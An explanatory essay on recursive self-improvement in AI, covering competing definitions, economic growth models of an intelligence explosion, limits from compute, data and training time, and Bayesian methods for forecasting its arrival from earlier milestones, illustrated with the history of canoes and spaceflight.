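# Recursive self-improvement: do early AI capabilities predict when it will arrive?

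## What recursive self-improvement is, and which event is to be dated

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more. The term covers both a program that changes itself and one that builds a successor, and it doesn't imply a particular speed. RSI was long a matter of speculation, but it has become a practical question because AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments for their next models.

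The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord, an online list of AI predictions, marks that forecast as incorrect.

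Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, introduced the word "foom" to the discussion in 2008 while debating the subject with the economist Robin Hanson (LessWrong has a guide to the exchange, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). His post of 1 December argued that a process able to improve other processes should "flatline, or FOOM" once turned on itself, in the words of a summary reposted as *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*. Progress at anything like a human pace was the least likely result, on this argument. Foom now means RSI so fast that AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days to months. Takeoff means that transition at any speed. According to Thorstad (2024), *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days and moderate if it lasts months or years.

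Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later compared recursive self-improvement to a nuclear pile, whose behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For AI, he called the corresponding outcomes a fizzle (k below 1), a combustion (slightly above 1, with economic growth speeding up gradually) and an explosion (far above 1). In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team drew a control rod out of the first such pile in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, until Fermi ordered one more pull of twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes. Fermi could name the step in advance because he understood uranium and had done the calculation; he could not have predicted it from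 the earlier readings alone, which all levelled off. Yudkowsky observed that nobody understands cognitive algorithms that well, and he listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things that people probably cannot know.

A forecaster may still hope to learn something from abilities that arrive earlier. A milestone is a capability defined well enough that observers can agree on whether and when a system reached it. Simple abilities come before recursive self-improvement (RSI). Their arrival may help predict when RSI will come, or it may show only that RSI has not come yet. To find out which, we first need to define what counts as the arrival of RSI.

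### The events that share the name

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses the term most broadly. His *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it to everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, even when the gains soon fade. In that sense RSI has already begun. Ord's examples go back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better methods for training neural networks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has written that the takeoff towards fully automated AI research is under way. Both remarks appear in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

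Other people reserve the term for something much stronger. The opening post of the forum discussion *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an "easy" form, in which AI researchers replace human ones and train new systems, from a "hard" form, in which a system rebuilds its own architecture while keeping its memories and goals. The poster suspects that the hard form may be impossible with neural networks. A commenter objects that self-improvement is a continuum. By some accounts, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, already writes most of the code used to improve it, so the commenter asks how small the human role must be for the term to apply.

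In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) largely set aside the contested term and define separate events. The candidates below are those events plus two earlier stages.

| Event | What would count as reaching it | How writers treat it |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists researchers | Researchers get more done with AI, while people still do most of the work | Ord already counts this as RSI |
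| AI does all the coding | AI writes and debugs the software; people choose the experiments and judge the results | The forum reply calls the present, partial version an early form |
| AI does all AI research | AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost | Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the name RSI for full automation |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs | Cunningham and colleagues make this their main question |
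| Intelligence explosion | AI progress keeps accelerating because AI does the research | Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter test: capability goes to infinity in finite time |

The events in the later rows of the table could happen in a different order. Progress could slow down even after AI does all AI research, if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. Good did not allow for this possibility when he wrote "unquestionably". The reverse order is also possible. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models the whole research system, including people, and finds that it can begin to amplify its own gains while humans still take part. There is no fixed level of AI ability at which this begins. Cunningham and colleagues define the third event by AI's ability and cost rather than its use, so a laboratory might reach it and still employ researchers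 because of regulation or slow adoption.

Published forecasts about RSI can seem to disagree when they are about different events. Cunningham and colleagues cite Clark's May 2026 estimate of a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. They also cite an August 2025 survey in which METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, asked for the chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. These figures are not directly comparable with Clark's, because he was forecasting an ability and the panel was forecasting a rate of growth.

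A gap of this kind can also arise within one forecaster's views, without contradiction. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate a 30% to 60% chance that full automation of AI research leads to an explosion, assuming a fixed stock of computer hardware and no social barriers. A forecaster who accepts both that estimate and Clark's gives a 60% chance of automation by the end of 2028, and an 18% to 36% chance that automation arrives by then and leads to an explosion. She can name 2028 as the year by which automation is more likely than not, but she may have no such year for the explosion, because her probability for it might never pass 50%.

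### How the loop works

Most current models of RSI descend from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological growth. In Ord's notation it reads:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour and δ is its basic productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, is the return to more research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work and get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. It is usually above zero, which is one of the better supported facts in the economics of innovation. Thorstad cites Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware's capacity about every two years. Research productivity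 fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept the doubling going by spending enormously more labour and money.

The loop closes when AI supplies the labour. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, i.e. how much research work a given computer can deliver, and let C stand for the computing power devoted to research. The labour available is then C times A. Substituting this for L gives Ord's equation for AI doing the research:

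dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who find improvements sooner, and those improvements make the software better again. Meanwhile, the easy improvements run out. Whether the process speeds up depends on which effect is larger. With computing power fixed, A grows at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Doubling A requires an increase proportional to A, so the time it takes is proportional to A^(β−λ). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

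If the first doubling takes 12 months, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each later doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. Infinitely many doublings would take only about 41 months in total. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before, so the first three take 12, 17 and 24 months, and the total has no limit. An eightfold improvement needs about 26 months in the accelerating case and 53 in the slowing one. If λ and β are equal, every doubling takes 12 months and growth is exponential.

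All of these paths begin with the same year-long doubling, so an observer could not tell from the first doubling after automation which path the world was on. The example also shows that a forecaster might have to give two dates, one for automation and one for the explosion. If AI took over all AI research in January 2029 and the accelerating case held, the equation's explosion would come in June 2032.

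Eth and Davidson explain the same contest with a toy model in which all progress consists of papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it lasts 1.5 months, and if that pattern continues, efficiency becomes infinite after 8 months. The boundary between slowing and accelerating progress is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

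Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson sum this up in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. An r above 1 produces what they call a software intelligence explosion, an acceleration driven by better software alone, and an r below 1 produces a fizzle. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1+λ−β. Eth and Davidson's r corresponds to λ/β. Both pass 1 when λ equals β.) If the first doubling takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days with r = 3, and 41, 55 and 74 days with r = 0.7. Even the fizzle at r = 0.7 would multiply the capacity of AI software about thirtyfold within a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable with the present pace from all sources together, so a forecaster could see rapid progress even if no explosion was coming.

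Eth and Davidson based their estimate of r on work by the research group Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. After allowing for gains in capability that measures of efficiency miss, Eth and Davidson settled on roughly 1 to 4. This range is wide, and much of it comes from fields remote from modern language models. It also describes a period when computing power was growing fast, and they lowered it considerably when they removed the effect of that growth.

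### Why the length of the loop matters

Taken literally, a total of 41 months means that ability becomes infinite in month 41. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The usual view is that such a curve could fit well for some time before growth hits a limit. Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model in which the world's population followed a curve of this shape and reached infinity by 2026, but population growth slowed instead. He also objects more broadly that rapid growth often slows, so anyone who expects an explosion has to show that acceleration will last through many orders of magnitude. He argues that the leading philosophical defences have not shown this.

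Ord's own result concerns a different weakness of the equation, which treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain fed back at once. In practice, a laboratory must design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time is constant, or cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any period. Each generation adds a finite amount, so ability cannot reach infinity by any given date, however steeply the gain per generation increases.

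Growth towards a vertical asymptote (a date at which the curve becomes infinitely steep) requires the generation time to approach zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite time. Halving the time on every trip is fast enough. Ord cites a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI takes over the work behind Moore's law, so that successive doublings of computer speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, adding up to four years. Times that go 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum has no limit. If infinitely many trips do fit, adding the same fixed amount on each trip is enough to produce the asymptote.

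The accelerating case above shows how much this can matter. Suppose λ = 1, β = 0.5 and the constant are unchanged, but gains feed back only once every six months. At month 42, when A has already become infinite in the continuous equation, it is only about 17 times its starting value here. By the end of the fifth year it is about 400 times its starting value and still speeding up. This curve has no date at which A becomes infinite, although people living through such growth might well call it an explosion.

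Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall towards zero. Some loops are short, such as an AI agent revising the software scaffold around it in seconds, but they change only a small part of what makes AI better and would soon stop producing gains. Designing better pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord considers it plausible that growth would speed up from a human-paced exponential to a much faster machine-paced one, then level off as ability nears some ceiling. He adds that this would not guarantee safety, since a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

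Burtsev derives a compatible limit differently. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder, and gains amplify themselves when this ratio is above 1. In the simple equation the ratio is again λ/β. More computing power or staff can speed up the amplification only to a point set by the length of the development cycle. With a ratio of 2, a small gain can at most double once per cycle. The speed of progress is a poor sign of whether the ratio is above 1, because amplification just above 1 is so slow at first that an observer would have trouble telling it from ordinary progress, and heavy spending can produce fast progress when the ratio is below 1.

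Ord similarly concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the curve, no finite run of data can confirm or rule out an explosion that reaches a vertical asymptote. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after would look explosive, but it would never reach an asymptote if the pattern continued. This is a reason not to choose the last row of the table, in its strict form, as the event to forecast. The other events would at least leave evidence that someone could check at the time.

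### Compute, experiments and data

The worked cases hold computing power fixed and assume that progress requires only research labour. But AI research also requires experiments, which run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

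Because of this, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, so the range now includes values on both sides of the boundary between fizzle and explosion. They do see ways around the shortage. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. No one has yet established how far such substitution can go. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive.

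Training time is a separate obstacle, and Eth and Davidson are more hopeful about it than Ord. If the first training run after automation takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they will fit into 8 months. Eth and Davidson infer that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. However, this assumes that runs can keep getting shorter forever, which Ord doubts, and they concede that efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve models. The disagreement matters less in the near term, because a few rounds of shortening could bring a great deal of progress before runs reached any minimum length.

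Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been much faster for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithms help only as far as there is computing power to exploit them. AI progress would then stall until someone built more data centres, however many algorithms automated researchers invented. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that progress may have been faster for large training runs because researchers expected larger computers and looked for methods that suit them. If hardware were fixed, researchers might look for other methods and find them.

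People disagree more sharply about data. Transformer contrasts the views of Tom Davidson and Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the governance institute GovAI. Davidson expects AI to learn mostly from synthetic data and virtual environments once it has a more efficient learning algorithm. Reed argues that the skills of AI research, from judging which experiment is worth running to managing a huge computing cluster, depend on experience that nobody has written down. He suspects that even if every employee of the chip-maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting the data would take months, the first attempt would fail, and such problems would lengthen a takeoff by several years. Davidson's best argument is that humans learn from far less data than AI does, so a better algorithm must be possible. This shows that such an algorithm exists, but not how long automated researchers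 would need to find it.

Economists have tried to fit these limits into one framework. A 2026 working paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek adds loops that run through the economy, in which better AI raises output or revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. These loops can relieve shortages that software alone could not, but they are slower because chips take time to build. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on that paper, show how uneven progress can cut an acceleration short. Suppose training relies on two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that one became free, total efficiency would only double, so the acceleration would be a brief spurt. They think AI progress is more likely to accelerate in the near term in narrow, easily checked work, such as optimising code, than in the broad abilities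 that matter to the economy. The date of self-sustaining acceleration may therefore differ from one kind of ability to another.

The economists try to measure the loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. By their estimate, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Engineers at the company estimate that AI speeds up their work about fourfold. The economists consider that an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but that it is getting stronger and could become self-sustaining in the near future.

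The 15% threshold depends on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The same paper lists a newer estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the engineers' 9%, if everything else stayed the same. But a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or between 2% and 4% per point, which is below even the lower threshold. Research effort has also probably grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on the deciding quantity, which is how much extra research effort each gain in AI capability brings, and they have asked AI companies to publish the data that would supply it.

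## What an order of arrival can say about dates

Until AI companies release that data, forecasters have to work from indirect signs, such as the order in which abilities appear. Suppose an early milestone, A, comes before recursive self-improvement, B, where B is any one of the events that share the name, as long as the forecaster keeps to it. The order alone does not give a date for B, and what a forecaster can infer from it depends on why A comes first.

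### Why A might come first

A may be a prerequisite for B, as walls are for a roof. A may be easier than B without being necessary for it, as a canoe is easier to build than a spaceship. Or both may depend on something else, such as computing power or research effort, and A may need less of it. More than one of these can be true of the same pair.

Maps of AI progress often don't distinguish milestones that are necessary for later ones from milestones that only help. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed that experts list the milestones on the way to some major event and draw arrows between them. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. Experts can also give it the stricter meaning that A is necessary for B, whereas the looser meaning leaves other routes to B open. Cremer and Whittlestone made a trial map of the way to human-level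 AI, using interviews in which 25 experts described what current methods lacked. They drew the arrows themselves and called the result far from definitive. The map has no timescales. They noted that a warning sign is useful only if some time passes between one milestone and the next, and that in some cases very little time might pass.

If A is a prerequisite for B and has not happened, B cannot have happened either. This follows without any estimate of how fast research is moving. If B also needs some minimum time after A, the earliest possible date for B is later still. For example, if A has not happened by January 2027 and B must come at least three years after A, B cannot come before January 2030. Each further month without A delays that earliest date by a month. Ord's generation time, the time a laboratory needs to design, train and test a model, could set such a minimum.

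The limit is only as reliable as the claim that A is a prerequisite. Suppose a forecaster would give B a 20% chance of arriving this year if A did not matter, and is 90% sure that B requires A. While A is missing, she should still give B about a 2% chance, because somebody may find a way around A. Cremer and Whittlestone therefore looked for bottlenecks, which are milestones that every path must pass through.

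Once A arrives, the earliest possible date for B stops moving. If A arrives in June 2028, B cannot come before June 2031, but it could come that month, in 2050 or never. To estimate when B is likely to come, the forecaster needs a probability distribution for the lead time, and the arrival of A does not provide one.

The weakest case is when A is merely easier than B. Suppose that A takes five years on average and B takes twenty, that each has a constant chance of arriving in any month, and that nothing connects them. B will come first one time in five, so the absence of A doesn't rule B out. The arrival of A should not change the forecast for B either. Success at an easy task may bring success at a harder one closer, as many people feel, but only if something connects the two tasks. The inference then depends on that connection, not on the difference in difficulty.

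A shared cause is one such connection. Suppose A becomes possible at a certain amount of computing power and B at a thousand times as much. B follows A by about five years if computing power grows fourfold each year, and by about ten if it doubles each year. Because the lead time depends on the growth rate, one measured in one period may be wrong for the next.

The reason for A's timing also matters. If A comes early because computing power grew faster than expected, B will probably come early as well, but if someone found a trick that works only for A, the forecast for B should not change. If A comes late, the whole field may be moving slowly, or it may just be that nobody tried to build A.

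Biologists have a comparable disagreement about the major steps in the evolution of intelligent life. In the hard-steps model, each step was very unlikely and had its own low rate. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) proposes instead that the steps were fairly likely and that the Earth's changing environment determined when they could happen. On this account, the date of an early step is evidence about the state of the planet at the time. It is evidence about a later step only if we know which conditions that step required.

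### When an early sign does give a date

People can learn a lead time by watching the same sequence many times. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) did this with small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Across 80 training runs, a particular ability appeared after a known internal change, at about 1.19 times the training step, so a change at step 10,000 meant the ability was due at about step 11,900. In four evaluations, three of them blind, the predicted intervals contained the true time in 39 of 40 cases. Using the change as a warning sign also produced no false alarms in 33 runs designed so that the ability would not emerge, although a simpler version of the sign failed in all ten runs of one type.

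Nobody has yet explained the ratio of 1.19 or shown that the method works for the largest models. Recursive self-improvement is also harder to predict, because the method relies on 80 earlier cases to estimate the lead time, and recursive self-improvement has none. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends tracking the share of AI research tasks that AI has largely taken over, but leaves to future work which milestones correspond to which levels of capability.

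Without repeated cases, a forecaster can instead look at how fast the earlier milestones arrived and assume the rest will arrive at a similar pace.

### A worked example with two steps left

Suppose that B arrives when the last of five steps happens, and that the steps happen in a fixed order. Three have happened so far. The chance that the next step happens in the coming month is always the same, however long people have waited for it. Let λ be the average number of steps per year. Nobody knows λ, so the forecaster starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over its possible values, and revises it as steps happen.

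The gamma distribution is a convenient prior for a rate. It has two settings, a shape α and a rate parameter β, and here β is a number of years. The prior carries about as much weight as having already seen α steps in β years. Breheny, in lecture notes on Bayesian modelling, gives the rule for revising it after n more steps:

Gamma(α, β) becomes Gamma(α + n, β + total waiting time)

An exercise in the textbook chapter *Bayesian Analysis of Rates* on the waits between earthquakes starts from α = 4 and β = 3 hours. Observing a single wait of 3.2 hours changes these to α = 5 and β = 6.2 hours.

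The expected wait for the next step is β/(α − 1). Suppose the forecaster starts with α = 2 and β = 10 years, which gives an expected wait of 10 years. (The average value of λ is one step every five years, but the expected wait is longer because the lowest values of λ imply extremely long waits.) Three milestones then arrive in six years.

| | Before the three milestones | After the three milestones |
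|---|---|---|
| Shape α | 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Rate parameter β | 10 years | 10 + 6 = 16 years |
| Expected wait per step | 10/(2 − 1) = 10 years | 16/(5 − 1) = 4 years |
| Expected time for two steps | 20 years | 8 years |
| Median time for two steps | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| Middle 80% of the forecast | 2.4 to 41 years | 1.6 to 16.7 years |

The forecast wait for the last two steps is now much shorter, but it is still vague, with an upper end about ten times its lower end. Breheny warns against treating an estimated rate as known, which makes such a forecast look more precise than it is. If the forecaster took λ to be 5/16, its average value after the three milestones, she would get a range of 1.7 to 12.4 years and miss much of the risk of a long wait.

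The starting assumptions also matter a great deal when there are so few milestones. A more sceptical forecaster who began with β = 50 years would now expect to wait 56/4 = 14 years per step, or 28 years for two. In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, Spiegel and Turner (2011) asked whether life's early start on Earth shows that life begins easily. They had only that one case, so their answer also depended mostly on the prior.

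The example also assumes that the forecaster knows how many steps are left. If ten remained instead of two, the expected time at 4 years per step would be 40 years. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* considers a sequence in which the forecaster doesn't know how many steps are complete, only that the goal has not been reached, so only one step might remain.

A minimum lead time is easy to add to the calculation. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), which uses the hard-steps model to estimate how common civilisations are, subtracts any fixed delay from the time available for the uncertain steps. In the worked example, there is a 14% chance that both steps happen within two years. If B also needed two years of construction after the last step, it could not arrive within those two years, and the expected wait would rise from 8 years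 to 10.

### The assumption of a shared rate

The drop from 20 years to 8 depends entirely on the assumption that one rate λ governs both the steps already taken and those still to come. If the rates of the last two steps are independent of the earlier ones, each step still has an expected wait of 10 years, and the expected time left is 20 years however quickly the first three steps came.

The arrivals still shorten the expected wait in that case. The expected time to B was 50 years when all five steps lay ahead, and completing three of them reduces it by 30. The reduction would be the same if those three steps had taken half a century, because the forecaster learns only how many steps remain, not how long they will take.

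She cannot use the three milestones to determine whether all five steps share a rate or only the first three do, because both models make the same predictions about those three. If she gave each model a 50% chance beforehand, she should still do so now, which makes her expected time left 14 years, halfway between 8 and 20. To revise that estimate, she needs some other reason to think that the remaining steps resemble the completed ones.

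The remaining steps may come at about the same rate as the earlier ones, because the same researchers may work on all of them with the same chips and similar methods, and more money for the field may speed up all of them. But researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, so the remaining steps may be the ones they have already tried and failed to solve. If those steps came at half the earlier rate, the expected time would be 16 years. The rate could also rise, because AI that has passed the early milestones may help with the later ones. At twice the earlier rate, the expected time would be 4 years.

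Davidson examines the opposite extreme, in which a goal has several parts and the difficulty of each is independent of the others, so solving two parts easily is no reason to expect a third to be easy. He considers full independence fairly unrealistic. However, a model with separate parts is still better than one that treats the goal as a single task if just two of the parts are roughly independent of each other.

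Steps in the same sequence can happen at very different rates, as the history of life shows. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) models the origin of life and the evolution of intelligence with separate rates. It finds that the evidence favours a fast origin of life over a slow one by a factor of at least three. But intelligence took several billion years more to evolve, and the paper gives weak odds of 3 to 2 that it rarely emerges. A prediction of when intelligence would evolve, based on how quickly life began, would have been far too early.

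### When nothing arrives

Going without a new milestone is also evidence, and it moves the forecast later. At the end of year 6 in the worked example, the forecaster expects B in year 14. Suppose four more years pass without a fourth milestone. The shape is still 5, but β has grown to 20 years, so the expected wait is now 20/4 = 5 years per step. The two remaining steps should take 10 years, which puts the expected date of B in year 20. Each year without a milestone delays that date by a year and a half, one year for the time that has passed and half a year because the rate now looks slower.

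If each step has its own rate, a forecaster learns nothing about the remaining steps from how fast the earlier ones came, but she still learns about the next step each year it doesn't arrive. For example, four years of waiting for the fourth step raise its expected remaining wait from 10 years to 14. The fifth step's expected wait stays at 10 years, so the expected total time left rises from 20 years to 24.

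How much she learns depends on what she expected. In Davidson's framework, with one of his standard settings, a goal that had a 1 in 300 chance of success in its first year still has a 1 in 400 chance in the next year after a century of failure. If the first-year chance was 1 in 10, a century of failure reduces the annual chance to 1 in 110. A long run of failure is a strong reason to doubt forecasts of early success, but it barely changes the forecast of someone who always thought the goal would take centuries.

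*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives a simple formula for forecasting an event that has never happened. If T years have passed without the event, the chance of a further t years without it is 1/(1 + t/T). After ten years without it, for example, the chance of another ten without it is 50%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula predicts the event too soon when there is good reason to expect a long wait, because it works as though the event had already happened once.

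### Common errors

The order in which milestones arrive does not fix their dates, because the waits between them can vary. If the waits were regular, three milestones in six years would suggest one every two years, which would put B four years from now. In the worked example the waits are irregular, with a 26% chance that the next step takes less than a year and a 13% chance that it takes more than eight.

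Even if the past steps were evenly spaced, we could not use the sequence to date later ones either. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) works out what happens when every step would normally take far longer than the time available. In the rare cases where the whole chain is completed in time, the dates of the steps do not depend on how hard each one was. With five steps, their most likely dates are the beginning of the period, a quarter of the way through, halfway, three quarters of the way through, and the end. Even spacing in such a chain is therefore no evidence that the steps were equally hard. This result applies to chains that we know to be complete, and the chain that leads to B is not, but a forecaster can introduce a similar bias by studying only fields in which progress has gone well.

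Choosing milestones after the fact causes a related error. Sevilla and Erdil illustrate it with large earthquakes in Chile in 2010, 2014 and 2015. If the observation period starts with the 2010 earthquake, that earthquake was certain to be included, so it should not count as evidence of a high rate. The chance of another in the next seven and a half years is 62% if it is left out and 77% if it is counted. In the worked example, if the six years began with the first of the three milestones, only the other two count, and the expected time left is 10.7 years instead of 8. The bias is worse if people list only the milestones that AI has reached and forget those they expected by now but did not see. Writing the list in advance prevents both problems.

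Forecasters may also count the same evidence several times. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that neural networks with many layers, or the standard method of training them, laid the foundation for fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. A list of milestones might count these as three successes, although they largely shared one cause. If the three milestones in the worked example came from a single advance, they should count as one step in six years. The shape rises only to 3, the expected wait is 16/2 = 8 years per step, and the last two steps should take 16 years, twice as long as before.

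Finally, the necessary capabilities may not arrive together. Recursive self-improvement may require AI to write code, choose experiments and judge results, and an AI system that does one of these well may do another badly. Suppose three necessary capabilities develop independently over the same period, and each takes 4 years on average. On average, the first will arrive after about 1.3 years and the last after about 7.3, so a forecaster who took the first arrival as a sign that the others were ready would be about six years too early.

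## Testing the comparison with canoes and spaceships

We can test these rules against the history of transport, because we know how it turned out. Canoes and spaceships both carry people where they could not otherwise go, but a canoe is far easier to build. People can draw two opposite lessons about AI from this comparison. One is that simple craft came before complex ones, so simple AI skills will come before recursive self-improvement and give warning of it. The other is that people used canoes for thousands of years and could never have predicted from them when anyone would reach space, so we can't use simple AI skills to predict when recursive self-improvement will arrive.

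Both lessons can be true, since the first is about order and the second is about dates. But a warning is of little use unless it means something is near, and spaceships were far off for almost all of the time that canoes have existed.

### Lead times to the first crewed spaceflight

The oldest known boat is the Pesse canoe, a hollowed-out pine log from about 8000 BCE found in the Netherlands. The Wright brothers first flew a powered aeroplane in 1903. A German V-2 missile reached space in 1944, and the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961.

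| Milestone | Lead time to 1961 | What it shares with a crewed spacecraft | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesse canoe, about 8000 BCE | About 10,000 years | It carries a person and can be steered | Nearly everything |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 58 years | An engine, a light frame, control in three dimensions | A way to work without air, which both the wings and the engine need |
| V-2 in space, 1944 | 17 years | A rocket engine that carries its own oxygen, automatic guidance | About five times the speed, a cabin that keeps someone alive, a safe way down |

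The lead times get shorter down the table, but a short lead time does not by itself make a milestone informative. Scotch tape dates from 1930, according to an essay on the history of inventions in the magazine Asterisk. Its 31-year lead time is about half the Flyer's, but nobody could have learned anything about spaceflight from it.

How well an early machine predicts a later one depends on how much of the later one it already contains. Someone who understood the V-2 could list what a spaceship still needed and guess how long each item would take. Soviet engineers began by copying the V-2, developed larger rockets over the next decade, and by 1957 had one that could put a satellite into orbit. A more powerful version of that rocket carried Gagarin. A canoe builder could not have written such a list, because nobody had yet thought of most of the items on it.

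The choice of milestone has a large effect on a forecast. Under Sevilla and Erdil's rule, an event that hasn't happened in T years of waiting has a t/(T + t) chance of happening within the next t years. Suppose a forecaster in 1952 wants the chance of crewed spaceflight by 1961. Counting from the Pesse canoe gives 9/9,960, or about 0.1%. Counting from the Flyer gives 9/58, or 16%, and counting from the V-2 gives 9/17, or 53%. She needs to know something about rockets to choose between these, because the formula accepts any starting point and would give 29% if she counted from the invention of Scotch tape.

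By this standard, a program that plays chess resembles the canoe, and one that writes code and runs experiments for its own successor is much closer to the V-2. But the engineers of 1944 could tell how far they were from reaching orbit, because physicists had known since Newton how to calculate the speed it requires. The nearest equivalent for AI is Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which is much less certain.

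### Whether the order could have been different

Canoes were probably not a prerequisite for spaceships. Rockets began as gunpowder weapons and fireworks, and an inland people with enough metalworking, chemistry and mathematics could have developed them without ever using boats. Boats may have helped indirectly by carrying trade and knowledge between societies, but that does not make them necessary. The absence of canoes would therefore have been weak evidence against a space programme.

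It is often hard to tell whether one invention was necessary for another or only helped. The Asterisk essayist has built an online "tech tree" of more than 1,550 inventions, with over 1,700 connections between them. One branch runs from the Colt revolver to the cinema. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the revolver's turning mechanism for a camera that photographed Venus crossing the Sun. His device inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", which probably inspired Thomas Edison's film camera. This history doesn't show that cinema needed handguns, because Janssen needed a mechanism that turned in steps and the revolver happened to have one.

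The simpler invention doesn't always come first, either. Hourglasses need little more than sand and blown glass, and glass-blowing is about 2,000 years old. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans built fully mechanical clocks. The essay concludes that we can't extrapolate from the tree to find the next big technology.

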